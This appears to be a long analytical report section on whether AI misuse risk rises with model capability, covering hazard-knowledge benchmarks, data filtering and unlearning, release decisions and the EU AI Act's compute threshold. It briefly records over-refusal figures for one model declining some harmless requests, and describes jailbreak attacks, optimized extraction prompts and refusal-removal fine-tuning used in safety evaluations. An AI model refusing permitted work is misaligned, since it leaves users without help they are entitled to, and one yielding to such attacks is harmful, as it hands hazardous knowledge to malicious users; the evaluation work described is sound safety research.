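A model's danger depends on what it can do, which its residual doesn't measure. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. Such a model is just as dangerous even if other models of similar general ability would help novices more.

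Two made-up models show how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose evaluators decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it scores 70% on some test.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual | Above 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 78% | −12 points | Yes |
| Weak model | 40% | 52% | +12 points | No |

The strong model is the one that needs safeguards, even though it is further below the trend than most. It is worth investigating why the weak model is above the trend, because a larger model with the same training could pass the threshold sooner than expected from its general capability.

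Kimi K3 is a real example of the first kind. Although it was far behind the leading US models, it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so their conclusion doesn't extend to well-protected networks. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

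CWM had the lowest biology scores of Meta's four models, but it roughly matched human experts on VCT (23.8%, against 22.0% for experts) and HPCT (31.2%, against 31.0%). A low-ranked model can therefore contain a great deal of knowledge, whether or not a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

Developers often also compare a model with existing open models when deciding whether to release it. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially expand the threats comparable open models already pose. Meta used a similar argument for CWM, and OpenAI considered the abilities of existing open models in its decision about gpt-oss.

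This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release adds, since a dangerous person could download another model instead, but it sets no fixed limit. If every new model scored two points higher than the last and each developer considered two points immaterial, ten releases would add 20 points without anyone recording an increase in risk. Comparing each score with an absolute threshold would reveal that rise.

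### Evidence of real removal

A matched comparison is the best evidence and avoids most of the difficulties with reference sets, but it still has sampling error. For scores near 70%, two versions must differ by about six points on WMDP chemistry, or almost four on WMDP biology, for the difference to clearly exceed what the choice of questions could explain. Training more than one model of each kind would show how much scores vary between runs on the same data.

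A departure from the trend matters only if the model's general capability stays intact. If an intervention makes a model worse at everything, its hazard score falls, but the model moves down along the trend and its residual stays near zero. Researchers also need to test neighbouring subjects separately, since the unlearning method RMU greatly lowered virology scores but hardly changed the MMLU average.

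Different tests of the same hazard should agree. In Meta's comparison, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP cybersecurity score but solved the fewest hacking challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score and solved the most. With only 40 challenges, a difference of four could be due to chance. But someone who saw only the WMDP result might have thought gpt-oss-120b had lost some of its hacking ability.

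The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did better on this criterion. Their biology scores fell both with and without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked them with prompts optimized by a search algorithm to draw out the missing knowledge. Filtering resisted these prompts, particularly on questions without answer options, and on average did so better than circuit breaking.

Finally, restoring the knowledge should take about as much training as a similar model would need to learn the subject for the first time. Researchers should first train the model to stop refusing, as Wallace and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake a drop in refusals for relearning.

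A gap that closes during ordinary development offers little protection, even if it was real. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three months after Kimi K3 and was far better at hacking, although Constantin reports that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

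## How should the claim that risk rises with scale by default be worded?

The evidence on hazard knowledge supports only some readings of the common summary that risk rises with scale by default. "Risk", "scale", "rises" and "by default" can each mean several things.

### What the words can mean

Risk is much broader than a score on a knowledge test. A simple formula for the misuse risk that a model adds is

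*R* = *N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *S*

Here *N* is the number of people who want to cause harm and can use the model, *p*<sub>1</sub> is their chance of succeeding with its help, *p*<sub>0</sub> is their chance without it, and *S* is the harm from one success. Hazard knowledge mainly affects *p*<sub>1</sub>, and only if the model shares it and the user can apply it.

Knowledge can therefore rise while risk falls. Suppose 1,000 such people can download an older model, which raises each person's chance of success from 1.0% to 1.2%. A newer model would raise it from 1.0% to 2.0%, but its developer screens users so well that only 50 of these people get any help. The older model adds two expected successes and the newer one adds 0.5, though the newer one gives each person it helps a boost five times as large.

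Willingness doesn't follow capability closely either. When Ren and colleagues used three kinds of attack to get harmful answers out of chat models, resistance correlated with capability at −28%, −31% and −43%. With 26 models, a correlation has to be about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant. Only the third is, so there is only weak evidence that stronger models were easier to trick. Developers can also change willingness directly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

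*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that the benefit of a model may depend on how much expertise the user already has. It also notes that software that lets a model plan and use external tools can make it more capable, and can produce help that the model would otherwise withhold. A knowledge score may therefore understate risk as well as overstate it.

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the computation spent on training, or capability itself. Ren and colleagues' base models ranked almost the same by computation as by capability, with a rank correlation of 96.5%. Parameter count could be a misleading guide to capability. Llama-3 8B had a capability score of 1.10, while Falcon 40B, with five times as many parameters, scored 0.54. Llama-2 7B, which is almost the same size as Llama-3 8B, scored −1.86.

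The size of a model has since become an even less reliable guide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, although Moonshot built both on the same base model. "More capable" describes the evidence better than "larger", but a developer can't measure a model's capability until the model exists.

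"Rises" sounds like a rule for every model, whereas a correlation describes a tendency. It is possible to convert a correlation into the chance that the more capable of two randomly chosen models also has the higher hazard score. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with linear correlation *r*, that chance is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.875 for biology, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.88. At that correlation, the more capable of two models has an 85% chance of also scoring higher on hazard knowledge. The chance is 81% for chemistry and 84% for cybersecurity. If capability varied only half as much, as it might among the leading models of one year, the biology figure would fall to about 74%.

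"By default" can mean that nobody has taken steps to reduce the hazard, or it can mean whatever most developers do. These mean the same thing only while most developers take no such steps. Which steps are relevant also depends on whether the claim is about knowledge or risk. Data filtering and unlearning limit knowledge, while refusal training, request filters and access restrictions limit risk without changing what a model knows.

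The default no longer describes the risk from many leading models. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against weapons-related requests. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers did so because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices. Some of the models with the most hazard knowledge may therefore also have the strongest protection.

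### How published wordings compare

Ren and colleagues word their WMDP results most carefully when they write that more advanced systems are "more likely to possess knowledge that could be misused for harmful purposes", which is close to what they measured. They also write that models' potential for weaponisation increases significantly as capability grows. That claim would require evidence that the models can use the knowledge in long, practical tasks.

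In their discussion, they go further and write that improving general capabilities "increases the risk of weaponization and catastrophic malicious use". To support this, they would need evidence about users, access and safeguards, which WMDP does not provide. However, that passage is meant to rebut the assumption that greater capability improves every safety property. Showing that one property gets worse is enough to do that, so their argument would still hold with the weaker wording.

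The stronger wording reached a wider audience through *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, where Ren and several co-authors work. The newsletter stated that "models have more malicious use risk as they become more powerful". It drew the modest conclusion that scaling does not necessarily imply more safety. A rise in hazard knowledge is enough to justify that conclusion, but it is not enough to justify the statement about risk.

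Bengio and colleagues distinguish knowledge from risk. They find that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But they write that "substantial uncertainty remains about how these capabilities affect risk in practice", because weapons also require materials and equipment, and researchers struggle to measure how much a model helps.

The studies they cite have conflicting results. In one, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few, possibly unrepresentative participants, and the models they tested soon became outdated. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which came out seven months later, still describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed.

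This wording has the best support of the four, but it isn't reassuring. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. The law limits what researchers can test, so they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A model might help either more or less with the real task than with the substitute.

The claim that risk will inevitably rise with scale is much stronger than the claim that it rises by default. It assumes that developers will keep making more capable models, which is a reasonable forecast, although Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030. It also assumes that developers can't separate dangerous knowledge from capability, on the grounds that the understanding that makes a model useful to a chemist would also make it useful to a poisoner.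 A forecast of progress can't support this second assumption.

### From a correlation to an inevitable rise

The table lists four claims about hazard knowledge, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Among the models tested, the more capable ones tended to have more hazard knowledge. | Scores for those models |
| If nobody limits its hazard knowledge, a more capable model will probably have more of it. | Scores for a sample that resembles the new model |
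| Scaling up default training causes hazard knowledge to rise. | Experiments that change scale and keep the training recipe the same |
| Nobody can prevent the rise. | Serious attempts at prevention that all failed |

The claim about the tested models is well supported. Ren and colleagues found that hazard knowledge correlated with general capability in all three subjects, in both base and chat models.

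The forecast for a new model is less certain, because the sample contained only models with downloadable weights from 2024 or earlier. In the Llama and Qwen series, the larger model scored higher at every step, which supports the forecast. Scores are closer among leading models. In Reflection's comparison, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 on all three general tests but scored 1.2 points lower in chemistry, a difference small enough to be due to chance. "Probably" is the right word when two models differ a lot in capability, but it may be too strong for close rivals.

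Experiments on related subjects support the causal claim well. In Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered protein models, predictions for viral proteins improved greatly with size. These models differed mainly in size, so they provide better causal evidence than comparing models from different developers. Rathi and Radford found that medical knowledge also grew with scale, although their larger models were trained on more text.

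No published experiment has done the same for hazard knowledge in models as capable as today's leading ones. The causal claim also applies only to scaling up the usual broad training. A developer who improves a model mainly by training it on more code may raise its general capability while teaching it little virology. "Scaling up default training causes hazard knowledge to rise" is therefore a safer wording than "capability causes hazard knowledge to rise".

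The claim that nobody can prevent the rise is false if it means that no intervention has any effect. Filtering lowered WMDP biology scores with little loss of general ability, and it slowed the growth of medical knowledge in larger models. Whether anyone can stop the rise completely remains open. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly at hacking despite Moonshot's cuts.

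The rise may not need to stop completely, because slowing it could keep models below a dangerous level for longer. In biology, however, the matched comparisons cover only fairly weak models.

The claims in the table are about hazard knowledge, not risk. If they were about risk, even the weakest would lack evidence, because nobody has measured real-world harm, or help to potential attackers, in the same way across many models. Measuring that help would take large trials. In Hong and colleagues' trial, which had groups of 76 and 77 people, 5% to 7% of novices completed the three core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, or about 1,300 people to compare three generations of models.

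### A recommended sentence

The following wording fits the evidence:

> When developers take no steps to limit hazard knowledge, more capable language models usually have more of it, which can increase the risk of misuse.

The claim should say that risk rises with scale "when developers take no steps to limit hazard knowledge", rather than "by default", which could mean either without safeguards or under common practice. The longer wording is also compatible with the experiments in which developers did take such steps.

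"More capable" replaces "scale" because readers often take "scale" to mean size. Someone who needs to predict a model's abilities before its training ends can write "models trained with more computation" instead, but that wording will probably have more exceptions as developers find ways to train more capable models with the same computation.

The term "language models" limits the claim to the systems that Ren and colleagues tested. Specialised biological models learn from sequences and structures, so a score on a written exam is weak evidence about them.

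"Usually" is accurate because the pattern holds for more than four in five pairs of models, with exceptions such as Beam's low chemistry score. "Always" would be wrong, and "sometimes" would be far too weak. "Usually" would stop being accurate if new models without filters regularly became more capable without gaining hazard knowledge, as measured by tests hard enough to show a gain.

The wording "can increase the risk of misuse" connects knowledge to harm without claiming that knowledge always leads to harm. Knowledge that a model shares with a capable and malicious user makes harm more likely. If the model won't share it, or if the user can't apply it or already knew it, the risk may not change. "Increases" would be justified only with the qualifier "if everything else stays the same", and safeguards usually change from one leading model to the next.

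The sentence leaves out causation because most readers only need to know what to expect from a new model. A policy that limits computation to reduce hazard knowledge does depend on causation, so it should rest on the narrower claim about scaling up default training.

### A legal default that developers can contest

The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule can treat scale as a default without treating it as proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July still contains this presumption.

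The Act classifies a model above the threshold as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes a rule with exceptions in both directions. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will do so. The provider may argue that "exceptionally" its model presents no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

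In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) places the burden of evidence on the provider. It asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to include other relevant information, such as how they selected their training data. The Commission also calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but it does so when explaining a lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

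Beam shows why the proxy is imperfect. Its initial training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold, counting six operations per token for each of the 23.4 billion parameters that Beam uses per token. Counting all 501.3 billion parameters would give about 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, seven times the threshold. The legal total also includes later training, and Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips, which could bring Beam's total above the threshold.

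The presumption concerns general capability, so removing hazard knowledge may not be enough to rebut it. A developer who filtered virology out of a model that otherwise matched the most capable ones would probably struggle to show that the model lacked high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* seems to allow slightly broader arguments, since it mentions claims that a model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". But a biology filter wouldn't address cyberattacks or other systemic risks. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

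The rule relies only on a forecast that models trained with more computation will probably be more capable. It would still make sense if developers could prevent hazard knowledge from rising, because a provider would have a chance to prove that its model was an exception. The Act's definitions link capability to systemic risk, so the rule doesn't depend on a measured correlation between computation and harm.

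### Do the qualifiers give developers an excuse?

Critics could object that words such as "usually" and "can" help developers dismiss bad results. A company whose model scores high on WMDP can reply, perhaps correctly on both counts, that a knowledge test doesn't prove the model is dangerous, and that the model adds little to what comparable models already offer, as Reflection argued for Beam.

The objection has some force because evidence about real-world risk is hard to collect. If regulators waited for proof that a model had helped someone build a weapon, a developer could cite the uncertainty indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

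The remedy is to decide who has to provide the evidence, as the EU did. The recommended sentence helps because its opening condition leads readers to ask what steps the developer took. A developer who claims that its model is an exception should name the step and publish scores with and without it. Without that comparison, the expectation that a more capable model has more hazard knowledge should stand.

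Uncertainty can also lead to more caution. Anthropic's tests found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic released the model under those safeguards because it couldn't rule out that further testing would find such evidence.

Calling the rise inevitable would give developers a better excuse. If nobody could build a capable model without hazard knowledge, no one could criticise a company for not trying. Saying that risk rises "by default" keeps the company responsible, because experiments on filtering have shown that it has a choice.

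### What if most developers start filtering?

The default may also be changing. Bengio and colleagues list the exclusion of pathogen data from training among current safeguards, and Casper and colleagues found that some developers of open-weight models also report selecting data for safety. If thorough filtering became standard, "by default", in the sense of common practice, would mean training with a filter. The original sentence could then become false without any change in how models learn.

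There isn't yet good evidence that this has happened. Bengio and colleagues caution that many safeguards against biological and chemical risks have not been thoroughly tested, and that users can remove many of them from open-weight models. The filter OpenAI reported using had little visible effect on gpt-oss-120b. Specialised biological tools are even less protected. In a survey of 375 such tools that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% had any safeguards.

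Effective filtering could eventually weaken or even reverse the correlation, especially if the developers of the strongest models adopted it first. In the made-up example where hazardous texts matter most, a filtered model with a capability of 8 scores 33%, while an unfiltered one with a capability of 4 scores 45%. Ren and colleagues would welcome such a change, since they argue that researchers should judge a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale.

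The recommended sentence would still be true in that case, because it applies only when developers take no steps to limit hazard knowledge. But it would describe fewer models and be less useful for predicting the next one. Anyone who uses it as a forecast should therefore give the date and the set of models behind it, and say how many of those models' developers reported filtering or unlearning. If a model's developer reports such a step, testing that model is more informative than the trend.
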